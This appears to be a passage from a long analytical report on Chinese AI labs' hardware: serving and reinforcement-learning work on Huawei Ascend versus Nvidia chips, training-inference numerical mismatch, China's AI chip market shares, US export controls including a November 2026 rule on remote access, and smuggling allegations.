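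After porting a model, engineers still have to check its answers as well as its speed. For more than a week, one of Nvidia's own inference programs gave invalid output for V4-Pro without crashing, because a kernel was written for layers 4,096 numbers wide and the model's are 7,168 wide. Ríos and colleagues cite a test by Epoch AI in which the accuracy of Zhipu's GLM-4.6 on difficult science questions ranged from roughly 0% to 85%, depending on which company served it. The companies' hardware was only one of several possible causes.

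### DeepSeek's service on Ascend

Shan and colleagues report that DeepSeek's V4 worked well on only two platforms on the day of its release, Huawei's CANN and Nvidia's CUDA. A year earlier, only CUDA had been ready for V3 and R1. Huawei had prepared its port by working closely with DeepSeek before V4's release, which gave it an advantage over AMD.

DeepSeek had ported its software to Huawei's chips and served part of its V4 traffic on them from the first day, but a hardware shortage kept it from serving as many users as it wanted. It warned that capacity would remain limited until the second half of the year, when it expected more of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to the South China Morning Post.

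On 20 October DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software behind its service, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026)). On 1 December it added the production code for Ascend and published figures from its own service. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) says that they cover a two-hour period. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives the most detail:

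| Measure | V4.1-Flash on the Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|
| Average input | 98,440 tokens |
| Median time to the first token | 277 milliseconds |
| Output speed per stream | 137.9 tokens a second |
| Share of input already in the cache | 97.2% |
| New input processed per chip at full load | 26,030 tokens a second |
| Revenue per chip at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan an hour |

The figure of 138 tokens a second is the speed of a single answer, and it is far faster than anyone can read. 凤凰网's headline gives it as the output of a whole chip, but a chip normally generates many answers at once.

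The short wait for the first token depends heavily on the cache. Users often send the same long document or conversation again with a new question at the end, and the system reuses the keys and values it has already computed. With 97.2% of the input in the cache, an average request contains only about 2,760 new tokens, which take a fully loaded chip 0.11 seconds. Processing all 98,440 tokens would take 3.8 seconds of a chip's time. A service whose users mostly send new texts would need much more computing per request.

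The revenue of 117.9 yuan an hour is about $17.60. At that rate, a chip running continuously would earn back the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT in about 47 days, before the cost of electricity, servers and staff. DeepSeek calls the latency and economy of its service world-class, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. The published figures show that DeepSeek can run a commercial service on Ascend at a good speed, but they don't allow a comparison with Nvidia because they leave out how many answers each chip generates at once.

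MiniMax had also adapted its M4 model to Chinese chips by its release in December. Chi and Xu report that its founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. MiniMax had redesigned M4 so that only about 0.2% of the data enters its attention calculations, and Yan said the model's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. These details don't establish which chips MiniMax used to train M4. Moonshot's Kimi K3 could also be adapted to Chinese chips because its weights are public, but it is so large that every copy will occupy a large group of chips.

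### Dividing reinforcement learning between two makes of chip

Reinforcement learning combines inference and training in a loop. The model generates answers, and the training system uses their scores to update the weights, then sends the new weights to the chips that generate answers. A lab can run inference and training on separate clusters, which can use different makes of chip.

Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, tested such a division. The team came from a Beijing university and StepFun, a Chinese AI lab. They generated answers on Huawei's Ascend A910X, the BI-V150 from the Chinese company Iluvatar and Nvidia's H800, but did all the training on H800s. Their hourly costs show why this makes sense:

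| | BI-V150 | Ascend A910X | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $0.22 | $0.67 | $2.00 |
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 96 | 313 | 989 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | 800 | 1,935 | 3,350 |
| Speed per dollar of hourly cost | 436 | 467 | 495 |
| Bandwidth per dollar of hourly cost | 3,636 | 2,888 | 1,675 |

For the same money, Nvidia's H800, the Ascend chip and the Iluvatar chip offer similar computing speed, but the Ascend chip offers 1.7 times the H800's memory bandwidth and the Iluvatar chip offers 2.2 times. A lab gains most by using the Chinese chips to generate answers, because that depends mainly on bandwidth, while updating the weights depends mainly on computing speed.

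The H800 remained the best chip for very long answers. Li and colleagues wrote a scheduler that sends these to the H800s and large batches of short answers to the cheaper chips. When an unfinished answer moves to another make of chip, the system sends only its text, and the new chip recomputes the keys and values. Their scheduler generated up to 48% more tokens per second than the best existing one. A group of 16 Ascend and 16 Iluvatar chips with no H800s produced the most tokens per dollar.

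The mixed-chip tests used a model with only eight billion parameters. Its weights take up about 16 gigabytes, and the 20-gigabit-per-second link between the clusters could carry them in about six seconds. Sending Kimi K3.1 Pro's 5.6 terabytes of weights over the same link would take 37 minutes after every update. A lab training a model that large would need a much faster connection, or would have to let the generating chips use older weights for longer.

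Such a split could also explain reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, if Huawei's Ascend chips only generated answers for reinforcement learning.

### Why small numerical differences can ruin the learning

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes the weights in proportion to

reward × ∇ log p(answer),

where p(answer) is the probability that the model gives to the answer and ∇ stands for the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise it. Successful answers become more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. The method works only if the answers really come from the model that the system is updating. If one program generates the answers and another does the training, their probabilities can differ slightly even with identical weights, because the two programs add numbers in a different order and round differently. A change from CUDA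 to CANN also changes the order.

If the logarithms of the two probabilities differ randomly by about 0.001 for each token, the differences add up to about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1 over an answer of 10,000 tokens, so the two programs' probabilities for the whole answer differ by about 10%. Large differences on single tokens do more harm. *LongCat-Next*, a 2026 paper on another model in the LongCat family, describes tokens to which the generating program gave a probability above 0.4 and the training program gave one as low as 0.01. The paper attributes these differences to mismatches in hardware or numerical precision, and reports that a single such token could set off a collapse.

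*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect by training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model twice, once with the popular inference program vLLM generating the answers and once with a program whose probabilities exactly matched the trainer's. With vLLM, the average reward rose to 0.574, began to fall after 280 steps, and eventually dropped to 0.255. With the exact match, it reached 0.753. The difference came from the software alone, with no change in the make of chip.

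The same researchers also found that in the first ten steps of training a smaller model, 17.3% of the tokens they checked became less likely in the generating program when the update should have made them more likely, or the reverse. The weights had improved according to the trainer's arithmetic, but the improvement did not carry over to the program that wrote the answers.

Tiny numerical differences affect mixture-of-experts models more than dense models, because such a difference can send a token to a different expert (*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025)). Most leading Chinese models are mixtures of experts.

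*FP8-RL* (2026) surveys several remedies available to labs. The trainer can multiply each token's contribution to the update by the trainer's probability for that token divided by the generator's. In the LongCat example, the ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.4 = 0.025, so the bad token hardly counts. If the two probabilities were swapped, the ratio would be 40 and one token could dominate the update, so engineers cap the ratio or discard the token. They can also record which experts the generator chose and make the trainer use the same ones.

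These methods can work on very large models. *MOLT* (2026) reports a run with Zhipu's 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 in which the gap in log-probability stayed between 0.0003 and 0.0012 and the reward held steady. But the run lasted only 28 updates, whereas the collapse in the vLLM experiment began after 280.

DeepSeek wrote kernels that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, though this makes them somewhat slower. Getting the same result from an Nvidia and an Ascend kernel would be much harder, because the two chips divide matrices into different tiles. A lab that splits the loop between them will probably have to accept some mismatch and correct for it.

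How well that works at scale is still unclear. *HetRL* (2025), which divided reinforcement learning among three kinds of Nvidia GPU, left the effect of differences in precision to later work. Li and colleagues found that models learned as well with their scheduler as with five others over 30 updates. But they had excluded one of those five from their mixed-chip tests because it assumes identical hardware, so this comparison probably ran only on H800s.

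A lab can avoid mixing chip brands in reinforcement learning by running both training and generation on Ascend, as *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did in experiments on the 910B3. vLLM Ascend's *Release notes* describe a way to copy new weights from the training chips to the generating chips with Huawei's communication library. Training on Ascend would still require the lab to port the backward pass.

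### More than half of sales, but little of the leading training

Chinese chips passed half of China's AI chip market in 2026 while labs still trained the leading models on Nvidia's. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, gives a forecast by the research firm TrendForce for AI servers:

| Share of the Chinese market | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip suppliers, such as Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
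| Chips that Chinese internet companies design themselves | 20% | 23% |
| Foreign suppliers | 34% | 21% |

If the internet companies' own chips count as domestic, Chinese chips had already reached 66% in 2025.

These are shares of one year's market, and labs also use the chips they bought earlier. China's AI computing power grew by 146% in the year to September 2026, according to Chi and Xu, so about 59% of the total was less than a year old. If 56% of the new computing power was domestic and, to take a round number, 30% of the old, the share of the total would be

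0.59 × 56% + 0.41 × 30% ≈ 45%.

With the internet companies' chips included, the figure would be about 59%. Older Nvidia chips therefore explain part of the contradiction, but they are quickly becoming less important.

A share of chips can also differ greatly from a share of computing power. Deng does not say whether TrendForce counted units or money. If it counted units, and every Chinese chip were a 950DT and every foreign one a B200, a 79% share of the chips would provide 48% of the computing power at 16-bit precision. But many of the foreign chips sold in China are much slower than a B200. Market figures for China also leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

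A survey of buyers found a lower domestic share than TrendForce did, but a faster expected rise. In July 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence asked 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies about their spending. Their companies were spending 30% of their AI accelerator budgets on domestic products and planned to spend 46% over the next 12 months, according to *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026). The headline is too strong, since more than half of the money would still go to foreign chips. But if a foreign chip costs twice as much as a Chinese one, spending 46% of the money on domestic products would make them 63% of the chips bought.

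Sixty executives are a small sample, and plans can change when chips are scarce. Most companies in these industries also have no reason to pre-train a leading model. They mainly need chips to run models that others have trained, which is what Chinese chips do best.

Pre-training the leading models takes only a tiny share of the AI chip market. By Unemployment Labs' best estimates, the five clusters behind the models with a Blackwell trace contained about 6,600 to 9,300 chips in total. Chinese data centres received some two million AI chips in the first half of 2026, more than 200 times as many. Even if Chinese chips took 99% of sales, the remaining 1% would be enough for all five runs.

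## How labs get Nvidia computing power under US and Chinese rules

A lab needs only a few thousand Nvidia chips to pre-train a leading model. Some Chinese labs still use chips they bought before the United States banned their sale. They can also buy the weaker or older chips that American rules allow, or rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. American officials allege that some labs have obtained smuggled chips.

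| Source | Examples | Under American rules | Under Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought before a ban | H800 | Legal to keep and use | Legal, but not in new state-funded data centres |
| Permitted models | H20, H200, RTX Pro 6000D | Legal, some only with a licence | The government has discouraged or blocked purchases |
| Rented abroad | Blackwell chips in Malaysia | Generally legal until 19 November 2026; large rentals now need a licence | No reported ban |
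| Smuggled | Blackwell chips in China | Illegal to export | Customs officers have checked imports since 2025 |

### How the American limits developed

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls chip exports. It notified Nvidia and AMD of new limits in late August 2022 and issued general rules on 7 October, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). These rules covered chips that were fast both at computing and at exchanging data. To stay outside them, Nvidia designed the H800 with the H100's computing speed but cut the total speed of its links from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600.

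A year later BIS closed that gap by changing the measurements that decide whether a chip needs a licence, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. Link speed no longer mattered. The main measure became total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on:

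- H800: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,400

The main US limit on a chip's total processing performance, a measure of computing speed, was 4,800. The H800 exceeded it, so sales to China ended in late 2023 and Nvidia offered the H20 instead. The H20's fast memory and connections to other chips make it good at inference, but it has less than a sixth of the H800's computing speed. To repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training at the same pace, a lab would need about 13,700 H20s instead of 2,048 H800s.

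From 17 November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to another country (Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*). A Chinese lab therefore could not buy Blackwell chips for its own data centre in Malaysia unless the exporter had a licence.

BIS issued several more rules in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The December 2024 rules, summarised in Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), dealt largely with China's ability to make its own chips. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the Trump administration told its officials in May not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence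 Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

That decision left exporters unsure whether they still needed a licence to supply Chinese companies abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that they did, because the requirement predated the abandoned rule. American officials had been examining whether companies had used the confusion to ship advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries in other countries, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

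### Old chips and permitted chips

American rules don't stop a company from using chips it bought lawfully before a ban. Moonshot disclosed that it trained Kimi K2.5 on H800s. It released the model in January 2026, more than two years after Nvidia had to stop selling those chips to China. Chips bought before the bans could account for many of the models whose weights match the Hopper generation, but not for those that match Blackwell, because Nvidia only announced Blackwell in March 2024, when the limits already ruled out its sale to China.

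The rules for permitted chips have changed several times. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, and that summer it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the sales revenue. In January 2026 it made a similar change for the H200, a much better chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications, which the bureau had previously presumed it would refuse, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. The B200 exceeds both limits.

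Under the Federal Register text, Nvidia can ship China at most one H200 for every two it ships to customers for use in the United States. It must also show that sales to China won't take manufacturing capacity away from American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely. Every shipment needs testing in the United States before export.

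The H200 is the only permitted chip that comes close to meeting the needs of a lab that wants to pre-train on its own premises. It has the same computing speed as the H800 and more than twice the link speed, so DeepSeek could run its V3 code on it with little change. The RTX Pro 6000D, a card Nvidia made for China in 2025, is less suitable because it uses ordinary graphics memory and lacks fast direct links between chips. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have since ordered the RTX Pro 5500 in large numbers, but cards of this kind are far easier to use for inference than for pre-training.

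### Why labs could rent Blackwell chips legally

American export law originally dealt with goods, software and technical information that cross a border. When a customer in Beijing rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip does not cross a border. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Wiley concludes that before November 2026 the export rules did not bar data centres from renting chips to customers in places where shipping those chips would have required a licence.

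Because ownership mattered more than use, a Malaysian company could buy Blackwell chips and rent them to a Chinese lab that needed a licence to buy them itself. American officials knew about this gap. In August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas.

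In its November rule, BIS makes claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls those claims contestable. If BIS acts on them, some companies may have to defend deals that their lawyers had thought legal.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule closes most of the gap by restricting chip shipments rather than banning rental itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to a Chinese company. The same applies to computing power for companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, and for companies whose ultimate parent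 is headquartered in any of these countries.

"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. Using the speeds of individual chips, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s, or 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s.

Unemployment Labs' best estimate is that Kimi K3's cluster had 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, six to nine times the threshold. With only 330 B200s, the run would have taken about a year and a half instead of two to three months. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network, so an operator can't stay below it by splitting a cluster between linked sites.

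The limit is less of an obstacle to inference, because a few hundred chips can hold several copies of a large model and serve many users. BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show someone. ByteDance and Alibaba both depend on such systems. The exemption could be hard to police, since chips used to rank videos can easily be switched to training a language model.

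The rule also covers data centres that already have their chips. If one starts to supply a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Centres that were doing so before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gave 90 days as the delay before the whole rule takes effect, but that period applies only to these existing services. An operator that continues without a licence risks "future export restrictions", which would matter most if it wanted to buy newer Nvidia chips.

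BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban on large rentals. How much it restricts them depends on how many licences the agency grants. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and ordered the rule, so officials outside BIS may have a strong say in how strictly it operates. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.)

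The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk that chips will end up in China unusually high. This applies whoever the final user is, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter meets reporting conditions. The operator of ByteDance's site in Malaysia, which has some 36,000 Blackwell chips, may therefore need a licence to keep supplying ByteDance, and would need one for any new chips if it is not American.

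### What the rule means for Moonshot

Moonshot had been looking for more computing power for months. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the company planned a much larger successor to K3 and wanted more Blackwell chips for it. By early November, Moonshot was reportedly looking in Europe, where such rentals were still unrestricted (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). It mainly wanted chips for inference there but also asked about training clusters (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*). The November rule also applies to Europe.

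Within days of its publication, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The disputed Qingyang documents allow a rough guess at how many chips the deal covered. The rent in those documents was about $2 million per server, or 4.5 times the American rate, which would therefore be about $450,000 for the same period. At the American rate, $150 million would rent about 330 servers with 2,700 chips for that period, close to Unemployment Labs' estimate for K3's cluster. Moonshot may therefore have lost access to enough chips for a full pre-training run, though a higher price or a longer contract would mean fewer chips.

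Unnamed sources told Reuters that Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). The six-month figure matches the gap between K2.5, released in January 2026, and K3, released in July.

The forecast also suggests how much Moonshot depends on foreign data centres. If development time depended only on computing power, an increase from six months to twelve would mean that Moonshot had lost half its computing power. But some work, such as preparing data, doesn't get faster with more chips. If that work takes two of the six months, the rest would stretch from four months to ten, which means Moonshot would have lost 60% of its computing power. Its dependence on rented chips would then be well above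 the average of about 30% for Chinese companies as a whole.

Moonshot would have reason to exaggerate this forecast if it hoped to influence regulators. But it also plans to list its shares in Hong Kong early in 2027, and investors won't like to hear that its models will come out half as often. The estimate is for a complete loss of access, so licences, small rentals and any chips remaining in China would shorten the delay.

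American cloud companies could run some of Moonshot's inference. In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about offering K3 on their platforms, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Those platforms' customers would use K3 on the cloud companies' chips, so Moonshot could keep more of its own chips for training. But it would still need to find a cluster to pre-train K4.

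### The smuggling allegations

Officials and journalists have made separate allegations about DeepSeek and Moonshot, and Nvidia has disputed some of them. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large numbers of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The American notice of August 2022 covered the H100 before Nvidia had delivered it in quantity, so a Chinese lab with thousands of H100s in China could hardly have bought them before the ban.

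In December 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and called it far-fetched, but added that it follows up every tip. The traces in V4's weights have since made it much more credible that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, but chips rented abroad would have left the same traces.

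The main allegation against Moonshot came from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who said on 22 July 2026 that the company had acquired GB300 servers and used GB300s in Thailand. ChinaTechNews reports that Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

Kratsios presented both acts as breaches of the export rules, but the rules at the time treated them differently. Anyone who exported the servers to Moonshot without a licence broke the rules, whatever country the servers went to. Wiley's account of the law suggests that Moonshot broke no export rule if it only rented chips in Thailand from a company that had obtained them lawfully. Nobody has published enough about the Thai arrangement to show whether it was this kind of rental or an unlicensed export.

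The November report about 32 B300 servers in Qingyang is more specific because it places the chips inside China. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained an American licence for them. Moonshot disputes the documents. Nvidia replied that the firms involved are not its customers, but the chips could still be there, since a reseller can hold chips it did not buy from Nvidia.

Estimates of the total are rough. Stan reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis believes smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of banned chips into China. Even 100,000 would be more than ten times the number that Unemployment Labs thinks the five known Blackwell training runs needed together. Smuggling could therefore be a small part of the Chinese market and still supply the chips for a great deal of the pre-training of leading models. The Qingyang rent, if genuine, suggests that such chips are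 very expensive.

### What Beijing allows

The Chinese government has its own reasons to keep Nvidia's chips out. On 31 July 2025, soon after the United States allowed sales of the H20 again, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had advised companies against using the H20, especially for government work.

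The instructions soon became firmer. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D. In October the newspaper reported stricter customs checks on Nvidia chips at Chinese ports, which also made smuggling harder.

Beijing treated the H200 much the same way, but with more hesitation. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had been told to keep the chip out and that the government had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month it reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s. Yet Trivium China still described a lack of H200 imports that spring. The American conditions may be part of the reason, but the earlier customs order suggests that Beijing did not badly want the chips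 for its labs.

Publicly funded data centres must use at least 50% domestic chips, but an operator can meet the quota by running inference on Huawei's chips and keeping Nvidia's for training, so nobody has to port any training code. The stricter rule of November 2025 bars new state-funded centres from installing any foreign chips. Private companies can face restrictions too. The Information reported that same month that regulators had stopped ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres in China.

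None of these measures covers chips in foreign data centres. A Chinese company that could not import H200s could still rent the much faster Blackwell chips in Malaysia, so Beijing's import policy could do little to make private labs pre-train on Huawei's chips. The American rule of November 2026 now restricts such rentals. It may do more for China's aim of self-reliance than Beijing's own quotas did, at least among labs that had relied on foreign data centres.

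### Have the controls helped Chinese chipmakers?

Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and led it until he resigned a few days before the November rule, called the export controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Chinese chipmakers, which use the extra money, experience and government support to improve their products. The controls would then create the rivals they were meant to hold back. Huang had an obvious interest in this conclusion because Nvidia loses sales under the controls, but each step of his argument can be checked.

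Some buyers have turned to Chinese chips, and Chinese suppliers have gained market share. But Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20 and the H200 when Washington was willing to allow them, so some of Nvidia's lost sales resulted from Chinese policy. Other buyers rented Nvidia chips abroad instead.

There is better evidence that customers improve the chips they use. China Telecom and Huawei found over 150 hidden faults in one cluster, and DeepSeek has written software for Ascend that other companies can use. Huawei would have learned more slowly if its customers had been able to buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

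Extra money is less useful to Huawei in the short run, because memory and SMIC's capacity limit its output. American controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory cause much of that shortage. These controls and the controls on finished chips have opposite effects on Huawei, though people often combine the two when they argue about "the controls". A ban on Nvidia's chips brings Huawei customers, while a ban on machines and memory limits how many of them it can supply. Huang and the supporters of controls could therefore both be right, if he is talking about the ban on Nvidia's chips and they are talking about the ban on machines and memory.

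Huang's conclusion also depends on Chinese chipmakers becoming serious rivals to Nvidia. They already are inside China, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output, measured in computing power, is about 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei is also holding back from a full expansion abroad. It may become a strong competitor in other countries later, but so far it has not had enough chips.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese labs?

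Supporters of the controls believe a shortage of computing power slows Chinese labs and that Chinese chips can't make up for it soon. Moonshot's forecast, the rent in the Qingyang documents, and MiniMax's complaint that limited computing power held back its M4 model all support this view. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been.

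The evidence is weaker on how much the shortage has slowed the models' progress. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models. That is a small gap for companies with far fewer chips, and nobody knows how large it would be without the controls. Chinese labs might have caught up, or might have had less reason to find efficient designs such as DeepSeek's compressed attention.

Labs can also make up for scarce chips through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one from another company. This can save much of the computing needed to reach the same ability. A Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents found Chinese organisations using American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to offset the chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Kratsios accused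 Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, and Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation. If the practice is widespread, the controls have led labs to look for ways to use fewer chips as well as for alternative chips. A small gap between Chinese and American models would then be weak evidence that Chinese labs have enough computing power.

Supporters also argue that Beijing would have sought self-reliance even without controls, and the dates support this. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips an official goal in 2015. Huawei announced the Ascend 910 in October 2018, four years before the first general controls on AI chips. The US government had already cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American parts in spring 2018, but Huawei must have started work on the chip before then.

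DeepSeek and Moonshot built their software around Nvidia even though Ascend had been on the market for years and the government wanted companies to use Chinese chips. The US export controls gave private labs their own reason to consider those chips. Without the controls, Beijing's policy might have been much the same, and the labs might have ignored it for longer.

### How access to Nvidia changes the reason to port

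A lab that can get Nvidia computing power has little reason to pay for a port it may never need. But if it waits and then loses access, it has to port its code in a hurry while its next model is late. The choice resembles buying insurance. Let F be the cost of the port, L the cost of the delay if the lab starts too late, and q the probability that it loses access. Porting now costs F, and waiting costs F + L with probability q. The lab should port now if

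F < q × (F + L), or q > F ÷ (F + L).

If the delay costs as much as one training run and porting to Ascend chips costs half as much, the lab should port in advance when it thinks the chance of losing access to Nvidia chips is more than one in three. If shared software cuts the porting cost to a tenth of a training run, the threshold falls to one in eleven. The formula leaves out any benefit from the port if the lab keeps its Nvidia chips, and assumes that the lab could get enough Ascend chips.

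For a lab that rented abroad, q was fairly low while BIS considered cloud computing outside its rules. The November rule raised it sharply, even for labs whose data centres may still get a licence. That threat can make labs start porting before they lose any chips. Frequent policy changes also encourage porting, because a lab can't plan a two-year project around an H200 that either government may block.

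Moonshot's own forecast strengthens the case for porting its code to Ascend chips. If losing overseas computing power added six months to every model, a six-month port would take about as long as one of those delays, and Moonshot would have to do it only once. But porting wouldn't relieve Moonshot's shortage of computing power unless it could then get Ascend chips, and buyers of the newest ones wait more than a year.

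Under partial access, unlike a complete ban, a lab with a few thousand Nvidia chips will probably save them for pre-training. As the controls tighten, inference therefore moves to Ascend first, and pre-training can stay on Nvidia until very few chips are left. H200 exports would let labs keep pre-training on Nvidia for longer. The three million H200s in the Council on Foreign Relations article would have more than three times the computing power of Huawei's whole output for 2026 and would run the labs' existing code.

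Huang advised selling more chips to keep Chinese developers on CUDA for longer. More H200s would probably do that, but they would also give Chinese labs more computing power immediately. Whether the sales are worthwhile depends on which is the greater worry, a strong Chinese chip industry in the 2030s or stronger Chinese models now.

### What evidence would tell the views apart

The deadline of 17 February 2027 could help show whether the controls mainly speed up the switch to Chinese chips or mainly cause scarcity, because labs that rented many chips abroad, such as Moonshot, stand to lose more than labs with a large supply at home. If the controls mainly speed up the switch, the labs that lose access should move their pre-training to Chinese chips within a year or so and keep up their pace. If the controls mainly cause scarcity, those labs should fall behind the others or release smaller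 models.

| What to watch | If the controls mainly speed up the switch | If the controls mainly slow the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K4 | Pre-trained on Chinese chips, with a short delay | Late, smaller than planned, or still trained on Nvidia chips |
| Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028 | Rises with orders | Stays limited by memory and SMIC's capacity |
| Porting work if H200s arrive in quantity | Labs cut it back | Labs continue it under pressure from Beijing |

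The results will need careful interpretation because K4 is supposed to be much larger than K3 and would take longer to train even with the same chips. Huawei has also moved the training version of its Ascend 960 forward to early 2027, so a lab might switch because the chip is better, rather than because of the American rule. The test would also be weaker if BIS granted many licences or smugglers replaced some of the lost computing power.

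The number of chips Beijing lets in would be especially informative. If it let companies buy the H200 freely and Ascend orders then fell, Huang would have been right that access to Nvidia slows the Chinese industry. If it kept refusing H200s that its own companies wanted, it would be hard to argue that American controls were the main reason it pursued self-reliance. Beijing's conduct between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 points towards the second case, although by then it had faced controls for nearly three years and had good reason to distrust any American offer.
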